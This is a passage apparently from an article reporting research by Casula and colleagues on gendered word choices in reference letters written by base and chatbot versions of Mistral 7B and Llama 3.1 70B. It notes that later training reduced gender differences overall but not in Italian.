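The words that replaced the family roles are more informative. The chatbot versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B both had "dedication" among their top words for women, and both Llama chatbots had "experienced" among theirs for men. Either word would seem normal in a reference for anyone. They also fit the gap in experience that Guilbeault and colleagues found in ChatGPT's résumés.

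The later training seems to have reduced the differences overall. When Casula and colleagues grouped the completions by meaning, the chatbots' texts were more likely than the base models' to end up with others about the same job, and gender affected the grouping less. But in Italian, the chatbots used less agentic wording for women than the base models did. The researchers suspect that developers concentrate on English when they train models to avoid bias.
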